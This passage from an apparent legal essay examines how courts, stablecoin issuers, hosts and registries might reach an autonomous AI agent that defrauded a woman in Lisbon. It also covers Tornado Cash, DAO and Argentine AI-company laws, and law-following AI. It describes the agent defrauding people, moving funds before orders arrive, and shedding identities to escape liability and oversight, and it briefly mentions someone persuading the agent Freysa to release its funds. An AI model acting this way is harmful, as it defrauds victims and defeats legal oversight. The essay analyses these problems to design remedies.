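The order would be an ordinary injunction addressed to Circle, and the obvious place to seek it is an American court. She should claim the tokens as her property as well as asking for damages. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a federal judge generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before trial just to secure a later award of damages, but that rule doesn't prevent a freeze when the claimant says the assets are hers.

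Private claimants have obtained such orders. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York froze about $57.6 million in USDC in a lawsuit by buyers of the LIBRA token, and Circle blocked the wallets. The judge lifted the freeze in August because the buyers hadn't shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The woman in Lisbon would have a better argument for irreparable harm, since an agent that ignores courts could empty its wallet at any moment.

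A freeze doesn't return the money. To do that, Circle would have to give her 120,000 new USDC, or dollars from its reserves, and block the old tokens permanently. This should cost Circle little, because it would never have to redeem the blocked tokens. Circle would probably want a court order protecting it from paying twice if another victim appeared.

A freeze ordered in Portugal may be hard to enforce through the French company that also issues USDC. EU countries generally enforce each other's judgments, but if a court grants a freeze without first summoning the defendant, the claimant must serve the order on the defendant before she can enforce it in another EU country. She may be unable to do that while the defendant is unknown. She would also have to find out whether the French company can use the blocklist.

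### Exchanges

An exchange that keeps customers' tokens in its own wallets can hand over any of them, including ether. English judges regularly order exchanges to freeze accounts. But an agent doesn't need an exchange account and would struggle to pass the identity checks. An order is more likely to affect accounts held by people the agent pays. At least 80,000 of the woman's USDC has left the agent's wallet, and if some of it reached an exchange, she could ask a judge to freeze it there.

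A court can also take tokens from the wrong party this way. Brooke Law Group (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal set aside a judgment in *Jones v Persons Unknown* that had taken 98.2 bitcoin from the exchange Kyrrex, which was never a party to the case. The firm represented Kyrrex, so it is not a neutral source. By the time investigators trace a token to an exchange, it may belong to the exchange or to another customer, and that owner should have a chance to object.

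### Hosts and hardware makers

A host can switch off a machine, disconnect it from the internet, or refuse to renew the rental. A judge doesn't have to find that the host did anything wrong before ordering it to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores until the host knows about it, but courts can still order the host to end an infringement. The Ooki judgment also covers companies that host the DAO's website.

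The woman's lawyer should ask for an order that requires the hosts to disconnect all three machines at the same time and keep them intact. If the only copies of the key are in the three enclaves, wiping all the machines would stop the agent but make the 100 ether permanently inaccessible to everyone. Any rent the agent has paid in advance is also an asset, and a court could order the host to hand it over.

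A court-appointed expert might even be able to recover the key that controls the ether from a machine seized intact. In 2025 academic researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract secrets from several kinds of Intel and AMD enclave by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. The English judge who ordered Oazo to take tokens from a hacker's wallet authorized something comparable, but breaking into an enclave is harder and could destroy the key.

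The chip's maker may be able to revoke the certificate the chip uses for attestation, so that other computers stop trusting the chip. This could prevent the agent from passing its key to a new machine, but not from spending money from the old one.

The nearest precedent for an order against a manufacturer is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets American courts issue orders needed to support their jurisdiction. A magistrate judge granted the order and Apple challenged it, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case. It is still unclear how far a court can go in making a manufacturer defeat its own security.

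### Nodes and validators

The operator of an ordinary node can refuse to pass on the agent's transactions, but this achieves almost nothing while other nodes accept them. Many wallets and apps depend on companies that run nodes for them, and two of the largest, Infura and Alchemy, blocked requests involving the mixing service Tornado Cash after the US government sanctioned it in 2022. An agent blocked in this way could switch to another company or run its own node.

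Enough validators acting together could freeze or move the agent's ether, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 to reverse the hack of The DAO. Guillaume and Riva (2022), in *Blockchain Dispute Resolution for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, report that about 10,000 token holders had put the equivalent of $150 million into the project before a hacker drained much of the money. They think a second reversal is unlikely, because people need to trust that nobody will alter the ledger.

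That seems right for Ethereum but not for every blockchain. In May 2025 a thief took more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the smaller blockchain Sui. Without a court order, Sui's validators froze about $160 million by ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, then approved a software change that moved the money without the thief's key.

Guillaume and Riva write that no state authority had jurisdiction over The DAO. This goes too far, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that US securities law applied to the sale of The DAO's tokens. Although the law favored the investors, they had no obvious way to enforce it.

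A judge could order validators in the court's own country to ignore the agent's address. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, many Ethereum validators left out transactions involving the listed addresses, but others processed them a little later. An order to rewrite the software would need something like the developers' duty that Tulip Trading argued for, which no court has confirmed. Users are also unlikely to split their network over 100 ether, as they once did when $150 million was at stake.

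### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

The sanctions on Tornado Cash were a large-scale attempt to cut off software that nobody could shut down. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers, including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, put it on Ethereum in 2019. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a smart contract that pools deposits of that size, and later uses a kind of password to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If enough people use the pool, an observer can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony", after which nobody, including the developers, could change or remove the pool contracts.

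On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. The sanctions blocked any Tornado Cash property in the United States or held by Americans, and barred Americans from dealing with it. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury sanctions cryptocurrency mixing service Tornado Cash* (2022) reported that the list covered USDC addresses as well as Ethereum ones. Circle froze about 75,000 USDC, but the ether pools kept running.

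Six users sued. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, began using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his physical address. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in November 2024.

The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals that the unchangeable pool contracts aren't property because nobody can own them. An owner must be able to exclude other people, and nobody can stop anyone from using the pools.

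The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. He also rejected the services argument because a service involves human effort and the pools are a tool. He noted that the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

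In the ruling, Willett left open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can sanction, and he distinguished the pools from contracts that somebody can still change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) notes that upgradeable contracts may still be sanctionable. Congress could also amend the law.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, saying that it was using its discretion. It then told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot. The users still wanted a judgment, and in April the judge declared the sanctions unlawful, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that the judge also permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing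 them.

### The people who built it

Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Whirlwind of Change* that neither the ruling nor the delisting affected the criminal cases against the founders. Semenov stayed on the sanctions list under the North Korea programme, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering.

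On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025). Because a deadlock isn't an acquittal, prosecutors could try him again on both.

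In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says Storm knew that the service was moving criminal money, more than $1 billion in all. It says he and his co-founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits. The prosecutors' $1 billion figure is far below the Treasury's $7 billion, which may have included lawful deposits.

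An order that depends on property may therefore not reach code that nobody can control, but the law can still reach the people around it. Storm's case is a better guide to an agent whose releaser promotes it and takes a share of the profits than to one whose releaser abandoned it without profiting. Prosecutors also have to find the releaser, which they can sometimes do from the ledger. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the older mixer Bitcoin Fog. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

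A court can still decide who owns the agent's ether after *Van Loon*, because ether can be owned, unlike the pool contracts in that case. But nobody can obey an order to hand it over.

The ruling also gives developers an awkward incentive to remove any off switch, since doing so may protect the code from sanctions it would otherwise be open to. The prosecutions weaken this incentive, but only for developers who expect to be identified.

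### Money that moves before the order arrives

Money can be frozen only while it is in a form that somebody can block from moving. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading and lending services that run on smart contracts, often with no company that can turn a customer away. The theft of about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 has intensified the debate about DeFi. Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* cites lawyers who say that DeFi can help attackers move stolen assets beyond the reach of freezing powers. They think the theft shows what is at stake in a British review of financial crime risks linked to DeFi.

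The agent could do the same on a small scale by sending its USDC to a trading pool and receiving ether. This usually takes less than a minute, whereas even an urgent court order takes hours. Circle could then block the pool's address, but this would hurt the pool's depositors, and the agent would still have its ether.

Circle could act faster if it froze wallets as soon as a victim complained, but then anyone could have a rival's wallet frozen by making an accusation. Governments could also regulate the websites through which most people use DeFi. This would probably inconvenience human thieves more than an agent, which can call the smart contracts directly.

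### Writing a court into the contract

Another approach is to make the software carry out a court's decisions. On 5 November 2026, the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own commercial law, published a white paper proposing a "Dispute Resolution Oracle". An oracle supplies a smart contract with information from outside the blockchain, such as a share price, and this one would supply the decision in a dispute.

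EconoTimes' *DIFC Courts Propose On-Chain Enforcement for Digital Asset Rulings* describes how on-chain enforcement would work. Before they trade, the parties choose a court or another eligible forum. If they later disagree, the system preserves only the disputed asset while a judge, arbitrator or other human decides the claim. The decision-maker gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. The smart contract then carries out the result.

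This would solve the enforcement problem for anyone who used it. The DIFC Courts have not named a blockchain that has adopted the standard or given a date for a pilot. Guillaume and Riva note that private services such as Kleros already decide disputes on blockchains, but these services also depend on people agreeing to use them.

A voluntary court system can enforce its judgments only through smart contracts that adopt it, because a smart contract can't follow an outside instruction unless its programmer wrote a function for that purpose. The system can't reach ether in an ordinary wallet, which no smart contract controls. Somebody who designs an agent to defraud people has no reason to adopt such a system, and the agent's victims are unlikely to ask for one.

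The proposal could have more effect if a large issuer built it into a token. If Circle built it into USDC, the agent couldn't hold USDC without being subject to it. But Circle can already freeze USDC, so the main gain would be a fairer and quicker procedure, and a fraudulent agent would have one more reason to hold ether instead.

### Harm to other users

The more powerful an order is, the more likely it is to hurt people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

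| Order | Who else it could hurt |
|---|---|
| Block a trading pool's USDC | Everyone with money in the pool |
| Take tokens from an exchange's wallet | The exchange or its other customers |
| Disconnect a host's machine | Customers running other programs on it |
| Withdraw a chip's attestation certificate | Anyone else who relies on enclaves on that chip |
| Reverse transactions on the ledger | People who have since received the ether honestly |

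The Tornado Cash sanctions trapped lawful users' money in the pools, and OFAC reminded them that they could apply for a licence to withdraw it. Willett also noted that nobody can refuse an incoming transfer on Ethereum, so a stranger could put somebody in breach of the sanctions by sending them tokens through the mixer.

An agent could exploit Circle's power to freeze USDC by sending small amounts of stolen USDC to thousands of people. If Circle froze every address that had received any, most of the people affected would be innocent. A judge should therefore name particular addresses and let anyone affected apply quickly to have the freeze lifted. English courts also usually make the claimant promise to pay for losses that a wrongful freeze causes, though a claimant who has just lost her savings may not be able to afford that.

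### What the woman in Lisbon can recover

An order blocking the agent's own wallet is the most likely to help her and the least likely to hurt anyone else. She should report the fraud to the police and Circle at once, and ask an American court to keep her application confidential until Circle has acted, in case the agent reads court filings. If the order takes effect before the agent swaps the tokens, she may recover up to 120,000 of her 200,000 USDC, less anything other victims can claim. Otherwise, she may get nothing from Circle.

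To recover any of the other 80,000, she has to find out who received it. The DIFC Courts already let litigants use an outside company for this kind of tracing. Ideally, the tracing would find a payment to the releaser's exchange account, which would give her both a name and an account to freeze.

Ether has no issuer that a court could order to return the 100 ether. Her best chance is to have the hosts in Germany, Singapore and Texas disconnect their machines at the same time, then have an expert recover the key from one of them. That could cost more than the ether is worth, and if the agent has a fourth machine that nobody knows about, it can move the ether during the legal dispute over the first three. She could also ask the agent to send the ether back, since someone did persuade the AI agent Freysa to release its prize fund.

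## Giving an agent a home state through registration or incorporation

Courts have trouble with the Lisbon agent because it has no address, no owner and no legal existence of its own. Companies aren't human either, but courts can deal with them because a state has given each one a name, an address for court papers and the power to own property. A state could do the same for an AI agent before anything goes wrong. It would need a way to get agents onto the register, and courts in other countries would have to recognize the legal status that registration gave them.

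### Which law makes something a legal person

A company exists only because some state's law treats it as a person. When a foreign company is involved in a lawsuit, the judge has to decide which state's law determines whether it exists. English and American judges use the law of the place of incorporation. If the founders validly registered the company in Panama, it is a Panamanian company, even if it does all its business elsewhere. Under the rival approach, the judge uses the law of the company's real seat, the place from which people run it. Portugal's companies code takes this approach. A company registered in Panama with its head office in Lisbon would be subject to Portuguese law, and it might not count as validly formed, because nobody registered it in Portugal.

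The place of incorporation is easy to look up, but it lets founders pick the law that suits them. Using the real seat instead makes that harder but adds some uncertainty. A Dominican bill, the Senado de la República Dominicana's *Ley General de las Sociedades Comerciales y Empresas Individuales de Responsabilidad Limitada*, contains a compromise that favours people who deal with a company. They may rely on its registered seat, but the company can't rely on it against them if its real seat is elsewhere.

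EU law has weakened the real seat approach among member states. Überseering was a Dutch company that had come to be managed from Germany. German courts refused to let it sue because it had not reincorporated under German law. In 2002 the CJEU ruled that Germany had to recognize it as a Dutch legal person. Companies from outside the single market don't get this protection.

Neither approach works well for an unregistered DAO. It has no place of incorporation, so a judge who starts there needs a fallback. Under Swiss law, the fallback is the law of the state where people in fact run the organization, which is the real seat test again. If members vote from 40 countries, there may be no such place, although the location of the people who hold the administrator keys might count. The EU's regulations on contracts and torts don't help, because both exclude company law questions such as whether members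 must pay an organization's debts. A judge could easily end up applying forum law, as the American judges did when they treated DAO members as partners.

Neither approach applies to software on its own, because both choose the law for an organization, and a program on three rented machines isn't one. Even if a judge treated the machine in Germany as the agent's seat, German law has no category that would make the program a legal person. For now, the choice between the two approaches hardly matters for an agent without an operator, because ordinary company law treats software as a thing whichever country the judge picks.

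That would change as soon as one state made agents legal persons. An English case suggests that other countries might recognize that status. In *Bumper Development* (1991), the Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple in southern India claim a bronze statue that had reached London. The temple was a legal person under Indian law, though not under English law, and the court saw no public policy reason to bar it from suing. A judge might be more suspicious of an agent than of a temple. But when the agent is the defendant, refusing to recognize it would mainly hurt its victims.

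### What Wyoming and the Marshall Islands ask of a DAO

Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners normally risk only what they invest. The founders file a document declaring the company to be a DAO and identifying its smart contracts. They must also appoint a registered agent, a person or firm in Wyoming that accepts court papers. The smart contracts must be changeable, which rules out fixed code like Tornado Cash's pools. The company dissolves if the DAO does nothing for a year.

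Wyoming requires little of the people involved. Someone has to sign the filing, and the company needs at least one member, but that member can be another company and doesn't have to be named in public filings. In March 2025, the federal government stopped requiring American companies to report their owners. A releaser could therefore probably stay anonymous, though the registered agent might know who pays its fee.

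The Marshall Islands passed its own DAO law in 2022. The law also requires a local agent, as well as identity documents from founders and from anyone with a large share of the votes. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* points out that both states still assume a human is involved somewhere.

The main attraction of both laws is limited liability, which the founders of bZx went without when they chose not to register their DAO. But other countries don't always have to respect that protection.

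In Germany, a company's limited liability can depend on its home state. German judges apply the real seat approach to most companies from outside the single market, and in 2008 Germany's highest civil court treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership. A 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States protects American companies from this. If two DAOs had the same members in Berlin, one registered in Wyoming would probably keep its limited liability in a German court, while one registered in the Marshall Islands might lose it.

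### A company with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that ordinary American company law already goes further than the DAO statutes. On his reading, a company can outlive its last member and carry on under the direction of software. It takes four steps:

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
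3. She transfers the program to the company, along with any money it needs.
4. She resigns as a member and nobody replaces her.

The company still owns the money, and the operating agreement still governs what it does. The program directs the company, which is a legal person, much as a board of directors does, without becoming one itself. It can make the company sign contracts, pay bills and sue people.

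The obvious obstacle is that under the model LLC statute, which many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this rule isn't on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so the founder could override it in step 2. If a court disagreed, she could form two companies, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would then be the other's sole member, and no human would belong to either.

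Critics doubt that a judge would accept this. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that legislators wanted to let members arrange their companies freely, and never meant to give software a company. It is also odd to say that an operating agreement, which is an agreement among members, still binds a company that has no members. The two-company version avoids part of this objection. A legislature that disliked the idea could still prohibit it with a one-sentence provision.

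Lynn LoPucki, another American legal scholar, agreed with the argument but thought it was bad news. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that software could control most kinds of company in most countries, since governments seldom know who controls the companies they register. States also compete for registration fees, and companies can quickly move their registration. If Delaware banned companies without human controllers, they could move to a state that wanted their business. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because the threat of prison doesn't deter software.

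The warning about competition still holds up, but the warning about crime needs some adjustment because an agent no longer needs a company to defraud people. It can hold money in a blockchain wallet, which works much as Bayern imagined a bank might. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites him for the point that a bank could let accounts deal with each other on proof of a passcode, with no person's name on them. A company adds respectability, since it can rent an office, hire a lawyer and perhaps open a bank account. It also has an address where a victim can deliver court papers, so she is better off suing a memberless company than trying to pursue a bare wallet.

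### Argentina's bid for AI companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has made the kind of offer that LoPucki feared. In May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Futurism quotes Milei's promise of "non-human corporations" in which human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". He also promised to leave AI unregulated and keep company taxes low. El Cronista reports that current Argentine law does not allow a company without people behind it.

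The bill itself is more cautious. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, a company that AI agents run without employees would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The bill also creates a company modelled on the DAO, and The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists the people this form still needs:

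- a legal representative, for anything that requires a person's signature;
- a compliance officer, wherever money laundering rules apply;
- a promoter, who sets the company up and is liable without limit for the obligations of doing so.

The promoter is the weakest of these safeguards, because under the draft the promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. If the software later cheats someone, the victim must claim against the company's assets or show that a human administrator broke the law. The draft is stricter about ownership. Members must identify themselves before buying or selling shares, and the company dissolves if a change to its software removes the identity checks.

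The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that taking an accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619. Milei replied that a legal category would make AI businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would be dealing with a named structure instead of hidden software. This is a good argument about businesses that register, but it doesn't explain why the hidden software would be registered.

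The bill's future is uncertain. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that a Senate committee took it up again in August despite the criticism. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that it was still a bill in late September, and that experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called it a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but it puts human responsibility in its title and would require companies to identify their real owners. Morrison Foerster describes another bill that would create a national registry of AI systems.

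If the government's bill passes, a judge in London would probably recognize one of these companies because of its Argentine registration, while a judge in Lisbon would have to find its real seat. That might be the human representative's office in Buenos Aires, but if the representative only signs what the software decides, it is hard to say that anyone runs the company from there.

### Giving the agent to whoever captures it

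Every scheme so far needs a cooperative founder, but Fagan considers software that has already lost its owner. An automated newsletter could go on collecting articles, charging subscribers and paying its bills after the record of its owner disappeared. Fagan worries mainly about tax. A tax-preparation service with no traceable owner might pay no tax and so undercut competitors that do, which would give people a reason to disown their software.

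The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that when one agent creates another without instructions, nobody owns the new one. Fagan thinks old property rules can supply an owner. If the software sits on a server that only one person uses, it belongs to that person by accession, the doctrine that gives a thing to the owner of whatever it has become part of. If it runs in the cloud, it should go to the first party that gets decrypted access and takes custody, as a wild animal goes to its captor. If an agent isn't worth owning, a government or charity could offer a bounty for its capture.

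This approach would give courts an owner they could identify and locate, because an expert who broke into one of the Lisbon agent's enclaves would come to own the agent. But an agent, unlike a fox, can be copied easily. People in Germany and Singapore could each capture a copy on the same day, and each might be the first possessor under local law. The captor presumably also wouldn't accept liability for the agent's earlier frauds, since otherwise nobody would volunteer to capture it. The rule should cover only the agent, not what it has stolen. A person who catches a thief doesn't get to keep the stolen property, and the woman in Lisbon shouldn't lose her claim to the USDC because a stranger captured the agent.

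### Thin and thick identity

A state could also register the agent itself. *How to Count AIs*, an article from March 2026, explains why this is harder than registering a car. Several copies running on different models may look like one agent, and they can split, merge or disappear. The article distinguishes two kinds of identity that a register might record. Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal, which gives a victim somebody to sue. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals. The law needs thick identity when humans can't fully control their agents, because it then has to influence the agents directly, and penalizing one copy achieves little if another copy with the same goals keeps operating.

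The article proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the founders would have to disclose the human owners and that later changes in ownership would go on a public record, which would address thin identity.

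Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need to reach their goals. An agent with different goals might spend those resources on its own projects if given control, so the A-corp's current agents have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly lose money and disappear. Each surviving company should behave like a single actor with consistent aims and respond to the threat of damages as a sensible business would.

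The reasoning is plausible for agents that can get resources only through an A-corp. But an agent with a sealed private key can spend what is in its wallet without one, even though it cannot legally own anything, and that may be all it needs. A fraudster's agents could also set up a new A-corp for each fraud, with a new human front.

In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of escape identity shedding. An agent keeps its money and skills but drops the identity that carries its debts and bad record, as people sometimes do with shell companies. They propose giving each agent credentials that it can't transfer. This prevents an agent from buying another's good reputation, but it can still abandon its own identity and start again under a new one. Preventing that would require everybody to distrust newcomers, including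 honest ones.

### Registers, collars and insurance

Chaffer and colleagues credit the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield with first describing the need for legal infrastructure for agents. She said agents were joining the economy with "essentially zero" of it in place. In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry of large AI models, which would help a government keep track of developers. It would help less with an agent built on an open-weight model, because the developer is usually already known and the person who released the agent isn't on the register.

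Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering agents as well as models. They explain that today's technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their proposal, an agent is a legal object, not a person, and the register ties it to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms are attached to the agent, each act is checked against them, and the responsible person can revoke the agent's authority. They argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. An agent with no operator can't be registered, because there is nobody to tie it to. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limitations.

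A newer proposal does cover such agents. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and several co-authors. Like the Harvard scholars who compared risky AI systems to wolves, they borrow from medieval English law, here the Charter of the Forest. Agents with a principal would wear a "digital collar", an identifier that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Agents without one could incorporate, but to use the open network they would need assets or insurance to pay for any harm they did. The authors think these agents might choose to incorporate if they had no other way onto the network, which the article calls self-domestication.

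The proposals depend on different people to make registration work.

| Scheme | Who registers | Why they would | Who shuts out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO statutes | Founders | Limited liability | Nobody, since a DAO can trade without registering |
| A-corp | Human owners | Contracts and property that courts protect | Businesses that want contracts they can enforce |
| Hadfield's model registry | Developers | A legal duty | The government, until the weights are public |
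| Blycha and colleagues | A person or company responsible for the agent | Access to other organizations' systems | Those organizations |
| Boddy's collar | The agent's principal | Access to the network | Whoever controls access |
| Boddy's incorporation | The agent, or someone acting for it | Access to the network | Whoever controls access |
| Fagan's first possession | The captor | The agent itself, or a bounty | Nobody needs to |

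Most of the difficulty is in the last column. No single point controls access to the internet, so the practical places to check registration are the services an agent uses to make money, such as exchanges, social media platforms, hosting companies and stablecoin issuers. They could require a registration number from any account that looks automated. But an agent could pay a human to open the account, and a decentralized exchange has nobody to ask for the number.

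Exclusion also affects honest agents more than dishonest ones. An agent that sells translations to companies needs customers who can check its credentials, so it would register even if the insurance was expensive. An agent that makes its money by deceiving strangers would lose little by staying off the register, and would pay the highest premiums if it registered. A voluntary register would therefore attract the agents that least need one. It would still be worth having, since a missing registration would at least become a warning sign.

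Insurers don't normally cover fraud by the person who bought the policy, and a policy that paid only for honest mistakes would be useless to the woman in Lisbon. Legislators would have to make the insurer pay the victim even if the agent lied on purpose. The insurer would then want to inspect the agent's code and limit what it could do, and might insist on an off switch. That supervision would be useful, but requiring an off switch would rule out insuring an agent that nobody can switch off.

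### Ship registries and flags of convenience

Ships have long had to register with a state, and the results suggest what a register of agents could achieve. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies. In practice the link can be very weak. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners who like the low taxes and light rules. An American company runs the Marshall Islands registry from Virginia. In the *Saiga* case (1999), an international tribunal held that the genuine link requirement doesn't let other states challenge the validity of a ship's registration. A 1986 treaty that tried to define the link never came into force.

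A register of agents would probably develop as ship registers did. A small state could earn fees from thousands of agents whose machines, makers and victims were all elsewhere, and other states might find it hard to refuse them. The competition between states that LoPucki fears has already happened in ship registration. The Marshall Islands offers both ship registration and incorporation for DAOs.

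Port inspectors nevertheless police shipping. A ship has to enter a port to earn money, and inspectors can detain it whatever flag it flies. The rules for oil tankers are the best model for agents. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs insurance against spills, and ports in member states must check for proof of this insurance even if the flag state hasn't joined. Victims can sue the insurer directly, and the insurer can refuse to pay only in a few situations, such as when the owner caused the damage on purpose.

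Under a companion treaty, an international fund can compensate victims of an oil spill even when nobody can identify the tanker responsible, provided the victims prove that the oil came from a tanker. Companies that import oil by sea pay for the fund. A similar fund for agents would collect a levy from hosts, model developers or stablecoin issuers, and victims would only have to prove that an agent harmed them. Contributors would object that they did nothing wrong, an objection the oil importers could also make. The levy would be small as long as agents without an operator are rare. False claims are a bigger worry, since a person could stage a loss to an agent they secretly controlled.

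The comparison with ships is limited because a tanker needs a port to sell its oil, whereas an agent can do business entirely through smart contracts. Chaffer and colleagues pass on a suggestion that AI agents could have something like the transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. But even at sea, a determined minority of ships evade oversight. Tankers that carry sanctioned oil often switch their transponders off, and some fly the flags of registries that don't exist.

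### The Lisbon agent with a home state

Suppose the releaser had put the AI agent into a Wyoming company before letting it go. The woman would have a named defendant and could serve the court papers on its registered agent in Wyoming, without needing public notice or a token sent to a wallet. A Portuguese judge might struggle to determine where the company's real seat was, but would have little reason to let the company escape by arguing that its own registration was worthless.

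The company would also make it easier to find the law that governs the ether. If the company controlled the wallet through its software, its home would give the controller's residence test the location it now lacks, and a rival victim in Brazil could look up the same location.

Incorporation would also have disadvantages for her. A company can own property, so she could no longer argue that nobody else became the owner of her 200,000 USDC, and she would have to rely on the ordinary rules for undoing a transfer. Limited liability could also protect the releaser. Whoever carelessly released an unincorporated agent is personally liable if anyone ever finds them, but if the agent were a company, a court might limit her to the company's assets unless she can show that the releaser took part in the fraud or was careless enough to be personally liable anyway.

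If the law had also required $200,000 of insurance that covers fraud, she could recover everything from the insurer. But an anonymous person who designs an agent to sell fake investments won't buy a policy or register the agent in Wyoming. Her protection therefore depends on whether the unregistered agent could have reached her money.

The hosts in Germany, Singapore and Texas could have demanded a registration number, but the agent would then have needed hosts in countries that didn't require one. Circle could have had a bigger effect by limiting USDC transfers to wallets with a registered person or company behind them, because the agent then couldn't have received her tokens. But millions of people who hold their own wallets would have to identify themselves to use a dollar token, and the agent could have asked her for ether instead. A public register might have warned her if she had checked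 it, but victims of investment fraud often don't check the lists of licensed firms that regulators already publish. A compensation fund is the only one of these schemes that could have paid her without the releaser's help.

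## Building obedience to a legal system into the agent before release

If nobody can correct an agent after its release, its maker can influence it only beforehand. Registration schemes need somebody to remain responsible for the agent. An agent designed to obey the law could in theory operate without such a person, but its maker would have to choose which country's law it should obey, and the agent would have to apply that law with nobody checking.

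### What a law-following AI would do

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of agent that are loyal to a principal, the person they work for. An "AI henchman" will break the law for its principal when the benefit outweighs the risk, while a law-following AI will refuse, whoever gives the order. They argue that the state should require law-following agents where the stakes are high, above all in government.

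An agent loyal only to its principal still has some reason to obey the law, because the principal may have to pay for the harm the agent does. An agent without an operator has no principal to protect, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no such reason.

Older proposals had programmers translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments, search for the current versions and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They propose making obedience to law in general one of the agent's basic drives, and having the law impose duties directly on agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an existing parallel to this status in Spanish law.

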